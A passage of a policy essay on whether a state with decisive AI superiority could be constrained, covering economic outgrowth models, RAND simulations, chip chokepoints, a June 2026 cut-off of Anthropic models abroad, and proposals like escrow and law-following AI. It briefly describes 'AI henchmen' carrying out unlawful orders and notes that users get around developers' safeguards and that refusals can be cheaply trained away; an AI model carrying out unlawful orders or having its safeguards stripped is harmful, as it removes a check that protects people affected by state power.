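Rapid growth from AI could free a government from dependence on its lenders, and AI could also weaken the other ways foreigners put pressure on a powerful state. A rival's missiles deter an attack only if enough of them would get through, and a threat to stop trading works only against a country that needs the trade. Foreigners may also come to rely so heavily on the leading state's AI that they are afraid to offend that state.

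### Military advantage

Russia could still threaten American cities after the Cold War because an enemy could not be sure of finding all its submarines and mobile missile launchers. In a 2017 article, the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could make these forces even more vulnerable by combining signals from thousands of sensors, guiding interceptors or breaking into command networks.

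A state with superior AI would find it very hard to eliminate a rival's large nuclear deterrent completely. If a first strike and missile defences together stopped 99% of 1,500 warheads, 15 would still arrive. The attacking state would also have to trust defences untested in a real nuclear war. Nuclear-armed rivals may therefore keep their leverage longer than anyone else.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a country leading in AI could outclass their conventional forces much sooner than it could overcome a nuclear deterrent. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht notes that wooden warships had no real chance against steel-hulled steamships. He also cites press reports that the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, may already have used Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks while adversaries had no access to it.

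### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson, who researches the economics of advanced AI, explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and calls his conclusions tentative.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work would change this. A country could spend its output on more computers and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. His charts use the equation

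*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is output at the start, *t* is the time that has passed and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. At any moment the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and everyone else together has 40, with *k* at 1/12,000 and time in years.

| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Others' growth rate |
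|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 190 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% | 10.0% | 0.9% |

The others never get poorer, and by year 190 they produce nearly three times as much as at the start, but their share of world output has fallen from two-fifths to a twelfth. If *k* were ten times as large, this shift would take 19 years. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 200, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

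If he is right, a country could become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Courts and critics would have no breach to condemn while its lead grew. If the country later mistreated outsiders, they might be unable to punish it, even with a good case.

### Trade, supply chains, copying and precedent

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy than like the self-contained countries that the simple version of the argument assumes. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies already have more than half, and he thinks AI could get the United States there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during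 the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable gain relative to other countries would give the United States about 70%.

A leader would also struggle to replace everything it imports. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that the damage might be mutual and brief. If the end of trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would not change, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years. The leader could also cut ties gradually, or threaten to do so to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

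This reply assumes that a break in trade would hurt both sides about equally. In the example above, if the break cut the leader's output from 60 to 12 and everyone else's from 40 to 20, the leader would have only 38% of the total and would no longer be outgrowing the others. A country whose AI runs on imported chips could well suffer more than its suppliers.

The objection Davidson finds most persuasive is that countries that are behind can copy the leader. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that others had invented. AI is also hard to keep secret. Rivals can train their own models on the answers a leading model gives to paying customers, and can take apart any robot or chip they buy. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make, which would lower American output in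 the short run.

Physical production makes copying even harder to prevent. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn more if its systems could instruct workers in, say, a German factory. That factory might then build the first advanced robots, and those robots would build the next ones in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its German owners might keep most of the profit.

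The last objection is that exclusion sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. Members of a bloc who foresaw this might refuse to exclude anyone. Davidson finds this less worrying, because a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

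He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it had over half of world output, accepted some short-term losses and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks that effort might come from a group that had seized power in a coup, or from an American-led bloc trying to leave authoritarian countries behind. In the second case, America's allies would belong to the dominant bloc and might keep some influence over it.

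Claiming resources in space could make such a lead permanent. Without new resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead. Davidson leaves open whether rivals would let it.

### RAND's simulations of a lasting lead

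Davidson's argument depends on whether a lead compounds faster than rivals can copy the leader. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models this contest for RAND, an American research organisation. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. Such an advantage need not give the leader power to coerce anyone, and Sytsma takes no position on whether it would.

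The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Three feedback loops can widen these gaps:

- *Intelligence explosion*: better AI speeds up research on the next generation of AI.
- *Development flywheel*: wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI is worth using more widely.
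- *Hardware reinvestment*: higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, more learning and still higher income.

Copying and the follower's own adoption of AI work in the opposite direction. For the flywheel, when hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if

*β × ρ > a × b*

where *β* is how strongly wider use improves the AI, *ρ* is how strongly better AI increases its use, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and both gaps would close at 20% a year. The left side is 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly. In another, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and the gaps would close at 25% a year. The left side is then only 0.005 against 0.0625, and the lead disappears.

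Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, let investment respond either quickly or slowly, and simulated 20 years in each run.

In 2,024 runs, or 51%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. At that point, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap tended to close. In the remaining runs it was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Hundredfold gaps were more common when the leader had a longer head start. They occurred in 38.8% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62.0% with a 24-month head start and fast investment, the lowest and highest shares.

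The 51% depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not the probability that one bloc will dominate. An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap. Hardware reinvestment drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove two. Sytsma set the ranges so that about five-eighths of all runs would include an intelligence explosion. On that basis, nearly four in five of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the others. The result therefore depends mainly on whether a lead in AI research feeds its own growth faster than rivals can catch up by copying.

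Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supplies and infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

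| Follower's response at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the intelligence-explosion runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when the follower acted early, but this share fell quickly as the follower waited. Even when strong denial failed, it gave the follower more time, on average about 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. The last column of the table is less certain than it looks because it is based on only about 80 runs.

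The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and reliably stays under its owners' control. It treats each economy as producing a single good, leaves out alliances and trade in goods, and keeps the strength of each feedback constant. Sytsma notes that if copying sped up as the gap grew, the lead might level off at a very large size. For other countries, the most important assumption is that the follower has something it can withhold from the leader. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income may no longer make anything the leader cannot replace.

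### What other countries still hold

In late 2026, other countries can still withhold a good deal from the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI infrastructure but depends on foreign suppliers to build more. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory used alongside them. Leicht thinks countries that control such bottlenecks can keep their influence for as long as the bottlenecks last.

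An embargo would work slowly because chips already in American data centres would keep running. It would limit the leader's growth well before it reduced any of its existing capability. The threat is strongest while the leader still needs to expand, which fits Sytsma's finding that followers should act early.

The countries that control the best bottlenecks also have strong reasons not to use them against Washington. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from a factory in San Diego. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. The United States has already pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. If the Dutch government tried to restrict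 sales to America, it would face the same pressure and put ASML's supplies at risk.

China is freer to use its leverage. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Within weeks, the United States agreed to halve one set of tariffs on Chinese goods and suspend a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended the new controls for a year. A rival could therefore still seriously harm the United States, but China used this power to benefit its own trade, not to help outsiders elsewhere.

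Factories and skilled workers give more countries some leverage, because a new drug or robot design is worth little until somebody makes it. Leicht suggests that Germany, Italy and Japan could offer manufacturing skill, and India its biotechnology plants. But owners can sell factories, and Davidson asks whether American companies might gradually use their profits from AI to buy most of the world's physical capital. Chatham House advises countries to review foreign investment and block takeovers of strategically important AI suppliers. This can keep a factory under local control, but the factory no longer gives the country leverage if AI-run plants in America can make the same things more cheaply.

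Other countries can also use open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. The US government cannot switch off a copy already on a server in Nairobi or Jakarta. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the leading American ones. In May 2026, Leicht estimated in *Cut Off* that "fast followers" such as the Chinese company DeepSeek were six to nine months behind the most capable models.

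That delay matters more as progress gets faster. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a model eight months behind has 63% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every four months, the same delay leaves 25%. An older model may be good enough for translating documents or running a tax office, but it may not be for cyber defence, where attackers may be using a newer one. Leicht also warns that American companies are trying to stop followers from training on leading models' answers, which is partly how followers catch up, and that Chinese companies appear to be retreating from releasing their models openly.

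### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026, an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 quickly cut foreign users off from AI systems they had come to rely on. The order shut out Americans as well, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic objected to the recall of a product that it said hundreds of millions of people used. Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's best AI but could still use its older models.

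American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from its restrictions on the model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the organisations that regained access were American and that they run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. But in mid-July, Euronext reported that large British banks still had no date for access to Mythos, and that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly branches of American lenders. Anthropic had only begun to offer the model outside the United States and was coordinating the expansion with the government.

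Most foreign users lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks, while foreign banks waited longer for a tool that could help them find weaknesses in their own software. Foreign users also benefited by accident, because American customers had lost access too and had their own reasons to complain. With better identity checks, a government could cut off foreigners without its own voters noticing.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department sent it as a letter to one company, relying on its power to control exports that might help foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown, a law firm, the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access. A customer with employees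 in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Foreigners could not easily judge the order for themselves because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, the government had not published it.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) said that the "kill switch", a foreign government's power to cut off a service, was no longer hypothetical. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed a letter against the restrictions within a week. These protests may have helped, but no foreign government was a party to the settlement that ended the order.

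Earlier American sanctions had cut individual judges in The Hague off from their email and shopping accounts. The June order was far broader because it covered every foreigner who used the two models. DW reported that OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic, having been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### The choices of middle powers

A month before the order, Leicht had predicted in *Cut Off* that Washington and the AI companies would ration access to the best models. They have a security reason to do so, because the models have dangerous abilities, and an economic one, because chips are scarce. Each extra user of an AI model takes up computing power, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. He also expected the government to use access as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes, as the Trump administration had already done with intelligence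 and trade. A country that relied on American AI in its hospitals and banks would then have to consider that reliance when deciding whether to criticise American conduct.

Leicht is most concerned about middle powers, countries such as Germany or Japan with advanced economies but no leading AI company. He thinks that if these countries shut out American AI and protected their own industries, their people could still live comfortably. But their companies would fall behind those that use better AI, and the countries would have less and less to offer anyone else. He calls this future the "permanent periphery", where countries grow richer in absolute terms but have no influence over the states that lead in AI.

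His alternative is for a country to offer land, electricity and political support for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If Washington then tried to cut the country off, American companies could lose the use of computers they had already paid for, and they would lobby against the decision. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) instead urges middle powers to compete at adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies.

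This advice is risky because a country that uses American AI everywhere will suffer more from the next cut-off than one that refuses it, though it will probably also be richer. A guarantee helps only if Washington would lose something by breaking it. The data centres give Washington something to lose while American companies are short of computing power, but they would provide less leverage if the shortage ended or the companies could move the work home. Open-weight models and spare computing capacity would give a government something to fall back on, even if they were not good enough for everyday use.

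Leicht acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries usually have no strategically vital assets to trade. Mali grows cotton and mines gold, but it makes no chips or chip-making machines that an American AI company depends on.

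## What could still constrain a state with decisive AI superiority

Decisive AI superiority would put most countries in Mali's position, with nothing the leading state needs. Suppose a country of ten million people runs its hospitals and tax offices on an AI service from a company in the leading state. The service reads scans, checks prescriptions and works out how much tax each household owes. The country refuses to let the leading state build a military base on its coast, and the leading state orders the company to cut off the service. Surgeons postpone operations that night. The tax offices let most of their clerks go years ago, so they have too few people to assess taxes by hand, and the government soon has trouble paying its nurses.

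The two governments had signed a trade agreement that covered the service. The country can therefore point to a standard that the leading state accepted and then broke, but it still needs somebody who can impose a sanction.

### The cut-off before and after superiority

The table compares what the country could hope for if the order came from a very strong state, such as the United States today, with what it could hope for once that state had gained decisive AI superiority.

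| Mechanism | Before superiority | After superiority |
|---|---|---|
| International courts | Judges rule against the cut-off, and other states may retaliate if the leader ignores them | A ruling that nobody can make expensive to ignore |
| The leading state's own courts | A judge suspends the order, if the law lets the hospitals or the company sue | The same, while the government still obeys its judges |
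| Criticism from other governments | Allies withhold bases, intelligence or diplomatic support | Embarrassment, since the leader can manage without them |
| Criticism that reaches the leader's citizens | Voters and opposition politicians turn against the order | The same, if the press is free and voters care |
| Lenders | Investors demand higher interest if the cut-off threatens the economy | Little, if AI profits and fast growth cover the government's spending |
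| Customers | Other countries move to a rival AI company | Little, if no rival sells anything comparable |
| Suppliers | Makers of chips and chip-making machines stop deliveries | Nothing, once the leader can make its own |
| Rival armed forces | A rival threatens war, though rarely for another country's sake | Nothing that would seriously harm the leader |

Much of the right-hand column follows from the definition of decisive AI superiority. The two mechanisms that could survive both depend on people inside the leading state. A government that no longer needs foreign lenders or fears foreign armies may still need its citizens' votes, and it may need its officials to carry out its orders, at least until AI can do their work.

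### Sabotage between rivals

Rivals might try to stop any state from getting that far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back.

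Grant and Keohane would call a rival's threat against a data centre coercion. The rival is trying to prevent a lead, and it would make the same threat against a state that treated foreigners impeccably. Outsiders might still benefit, because a state that never gains decisive superiority still has to worry about its customers and suppliers.

A rival's threat to attack the data centres works only while it can reach them and survive retaliation. A state with complete superiority could block the hackers, intercept the missiles, run copies of its AI at sites the rival had not found, and retaliate at little risk to itself. The rival therefore has to act earlier, when nobody can be sure the leader will ever gain that superiority. A government that fears missing its chance may attack on weak evidence. Even a rival that could still attack would be unlikely to risk a war over another country's hospitals.

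### Promises made before anyone has won

Fear of such attacks gives a state that expects to lead a reason to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, AI policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Cutting off a hospital service would do less harm, but a promise not to do it faces the same difficulties.

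States can make such a promise most cheaply before they know who will lead. Suppose that two states are considering a treaty under which whichever of them comes out ahead must keep supplying essential AI services to the other. Freedom to cut the other off would be worth 10 to the leader, and losing the services would cost the follower 30. A state that puts its chance of leading at *p* gains from the treaty if

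*(1 − p) × 30 > p × 10*

If two states are equally likely to lead, the treaty is worth 15 − 5 = 10 to each, and both should sign. It is worth nothing to a state with a 75% chance of leading. A state with a 90% chance expects to lose 6 by signing, so it will refuse unless it plans to break the treaty later. A state that plans to do that would sign at any odds. Once a state has won, it loses 10 by keeping the treaty, so it will keep it only if somebody can make it lose more than 10 for breaking it. The United States may already think its chances of leading are too good to sign a treaty like this.

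Patell and Guest give two reasons why a penalty that looks large today may prove too small. The first is what they call the power shift problem. A fine of $100 billion would hurt now, but it might barely matter to a state that AI had made many times richer. The second is the type shift problem. The leaders who made the promise may lose office, or may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

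Spending money on goodwill in advance would not help much either. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend just as much to look harmless. A public promise at least puts the government's reputation at stake. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the voters gained from it. Other governments could hardly punish a state that no longer needed them. The state would still give up the chance to be admired and would rule as a feared tyrant, but Patell and Guest think this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself.

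They are more hopeful when a rival doubts that decisive superiority is possible, or expects any lead to be temporary. Several modest measures together might then be enough to persuade it not to attack. These measures would do little for the country with the hospitals. The United States has a reason to reassure a state that could bomb its data centres, but not a country with no missiles and few hackers.

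### Promises that somebody at home can enforce

A promise lasts longer if people inside the state can enforce it. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying his bankers, who could do very little about it. After the revolution of 1688 the crown depended on Parliament for money, and many people with an interest in repayment had influence in Parliament. In a 1989 article, Douglass North and Barry Weingast credited this change with making the government's promises believable. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

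A state that expected to lead in AI could similarly pass a law against sudden cut-offs. The law might require a judge's approval and a year's notice before the government could stop an essential AI service abroad, and might let foreign customers sue. In the best case, lawyers for the country facing a cut-off would get the order suspended within hours. The AI company would have reason to join them because it would be losing a customer. Foreign patients would need the company's influence in the legislature because, unlike England's creditors, they have none of their own.

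However, the legislature could repeal the law, and governments often find ways around laws they dislike. An American president who starts hostilities without Congress's approval must report to it within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. But the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", and the Trump administration argued that its strikes on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense.

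Patell and Guest want Congress to have a firmer say, but they point out that the law is hard to word. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. Secret operations are even harder to control, because a president who cites "extraordinary circumstances" can limit notice to eight members of Congress. Even a perfect war powers law wouldn't cover a cut-off, because it involves no use of force and can be done with just a letter, as in June 2026.

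### Chips and suppliers kept abroad

A state could also leave something valuable where others can take it. Patell and Guest call this escrow, after the arrangement in which a third party holds a buyer's money until a sale goes through. In their most practical version, the leading state would house many of its AI chips in countries it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitments, the host countries could seize or destroy the chips.

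This would work best if the country with the hospitals itself hosted some of the leading state's machines. It could then respond to the cut-off by switching them off, without asking a court or an ally for help. Some chips may be placed abroad anyway for commercial reasons, as at the planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

The threat shrinks as the leader grows. If a state's computing capacity doubles every *D* months, losing a fraction *f* of it sets the state back by

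*D × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))* months

Losing 30% of its chips would set a state back about six months if its capacity doubled every year. If capacity doubled every three months, the same loss would set it back about six weeks. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the escrow as the economy grows, but a state sure of its lead could stop. It might also take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of trouble, so the leading state would have to strike its victim and the chips at the same moment. A state with decisive superiority might well be able to do that.

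Depending on foreign suppliers has the same weakness. The leading state could choose to leave the manufacture of its chip-making machines to other countries, which would agree to stop deliveries if that state cut off essential services. RAND's simulations suggest that stopping deliveries has to happen early to work. Governments also want to avoid such dependence. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion in subsidies to bring chip manufacturing to the United States so that no foreign government could interrupt the supply. Patell and Guest concede that the United States seems very unlikely to accept escrow today, and they are not sure that it should.

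### Citizens, officials and company staff

The best evidence that citizens can restrain a dominant state for the sake of outsiders comes from Britain. Campaigners began organising against the Atlantic slave trade in 1787, and in 1792 nearly 400,000 people, many of whom could not vote, signed petitions against it. Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807, when Britain had by far the world's strongest navy and no foreign power could have forced it to. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in a 1999 article that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for about 60 years.

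Sceptics who believe that only countervailing power restrains a state have trouble explaining why Britain ended its slave trade. But the campaign took 20 years to achieve that, and Parliament did not vote to abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833. A hospital cannot wait that long for its software. Its patients would also compete for voters' attention with every other issue in the leading state, although foreign criticism might help their supporters through the ripple effects that Keohane described.

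Officials can restrain their own government quickly. In December 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, approved harsh interrogation methods for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Alberto Mora, the navy's top civilian lawyer, warned that they could amount to torture. In January he threatened to put his objections in a signed memo, and Rumsfeld suspended the methods the same day. But that April Rumsfeld approved a revised list, and nobody told Mora.

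Staff at AI companies also have some power to constrain a state while they are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

A cut-off is especially hard to resist from inside because so few people are needed to carry it out. Occupying a country requires thousands of soldiers, any of whom might refuse, whereas an official can write a letter and an engineer can disable an account. Managers at the AI company would face legal penalties if they refused. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the June 2026 order disproportionate but obeyed it. Its staff could have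 resigned in protest, but that would not have turned the models back on.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Even these few people may become unnecessary. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers a government that relies on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as a skilled employee would. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, and such people sometimes refuse illegal orders because they think the orders wrong or fear prosecution. "AI henchmen", the paper's term for agents whose only goal is to please their boss, have no such scruples and cannot go to prison.

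Victims may also lose their legal remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a rude prisoner by withholding his medicine until his eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

Under one proposal, AI agents, especially those in government, would refuse to break the law even when their users told them to. The government would have to show that an agent reliably followed the law before using it for sensitive work. AI systems can already read statutes and reason about them, so nobody would need to translate every law into computer code.

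In the best case, this would protect the hospitals better than Mora could protect the prisoners at Guantánamo. If the law forbade the cut-off, every AI agent that the government asked to prepare or enforce the order would refuse, and the government could not replace them one at a time with more compliant agents. It would have to use people or retrain its systems, which would take time and might leave evidence.

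But a law-following agent protects foreigners only as well as the law does. O'Keefe and colleagues are not sure which laws should bind AI agents, but they give priority to the constitution, criminal law and basic rules on compensation for injuries. Those laws give little protection to most people outside the United States. Unless Congress had passed something like the law against cut-offs, an agent might correctly conclude that the order was legal and carry it out.

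Existing laws may also miss new kinds of harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that rules written for people can fail when an act that is harmless from one person becomes harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, the law might sensibly let a company close a customer's account without anyone having considered what would happen if the company closed a whole country's accounts in a second.

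Someone also has to decide what the law means. American presidents can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject them. They suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule. But many disputes about presidential power never reach a court, and a dispute over a cut-off that the government defended on national security grounds could easily be among them.

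Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the proposal to duties that states owe one another. A government's AI agents would refuse to breach a treaty that it had designated for them to follow, and the treaty could name an independent body to interpret it. This would suit the hospitals better than domestic law, because their own government would have helped to write the treaty. Treaty-following agents could also make early agreements easier to reach, since, as *Law-Following AI 3* points out, a state will hesitate to sign with a partner that cannot show its AI agents will comply. Maas and Olasunkanmi share Patell and Guest's worry that a leader could withdraw its promises to share AI's benefits as its lead grew, and they suggest that treaty-following agents might make those promises nearly irrevocable.

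This version covers only AI agents that states use, so it would not bind the company that supplied the hospitals. A minister could still write to the company without using an AI agent. The leading state could also withdraw from the treaty, as the United States has done with several treaties under which other countries sued it, or tell its agents to follow a different treaty.

The technology is also unreliable. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Patell and Guest note that users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and that anyone with a full copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Foreigners would have to check that the government had not done this, or run a system that refuses less in a secret data centre. Each AI system would also have to refuse to help build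 a successor without the same limits.

Engineers might eventually solve these problems, but a limit that nobody could ever remove would be dangerous. People may later find a flaw in the AI system that they need to correct, and the same technique could make a bad rule permanent. The leading state therefore has to keep some way of changing its AI, but outsiders are safe only if it cannot make changes at will. Requiring a court or an elected opposition to approve any change would help, provided the government could not also change who sat on the court.

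### Whether democratic leadership is enough

Some people think it matters most which state leads. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead of China's Communist Party because the political system that builds the best AI will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest their opponents. AI could do that work, and the Chinese government already uses it for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang. A close race would also push companies to release systems before they were safe.

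The company therefore wants tighter controls on chips and on Chinese efforts to copy American models, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects such a lead to attract partners and make China more willing to negotiate over safety. The near-term lead it calls for is much less than decisive superiority, and it rejects the idea that one side will win conclusively.

Outsiders have good reason to prefer a democratic leader. British campaigners could petition Parliament, and Mora could challenge his superiors without fearing for his life. If a democracy cut off the hospitals, journalists could report the deaths, the company could go to court, and the next government might reverse the order. An autocracy might imprison people who tried any of this, and a leader with AI police would have even less need to listen to them.

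But democracies answer to their own citizens, who might gain from the base their government wanted. In Anthropic's more hopeful scenario, American AI becomes the backbone of the world economy, which would put many more countries in the hospitals' position. The company published the paper on 14 May 2026, and 29 days later an elected government ordered the June cut-off. Anthropic sells American AI abroad, so it has a commercial interest in other countries relying on that AI.

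The argument about repression applies to democracies too. If a dictator with AI no longer needs obedient police, an elected government with AI may no longer need officials like Mora. Its elections and courts would still protect its citizens to some extent, but foreigners have often depended on the conscience of the people carrying out orders.

Some advocates of American leadership would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China and other rivals a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the benefits of AI, and they would accept limits on dangerous systems. The rivals would probably agree because they had no better choice, but they would have just lost the power to enforce the promise. A democracy that meant to treat outsiders well could give them enforceable rights earlier, while it still needed their chips, markets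 and bases, and accept that it would sometimes lose to them in court.
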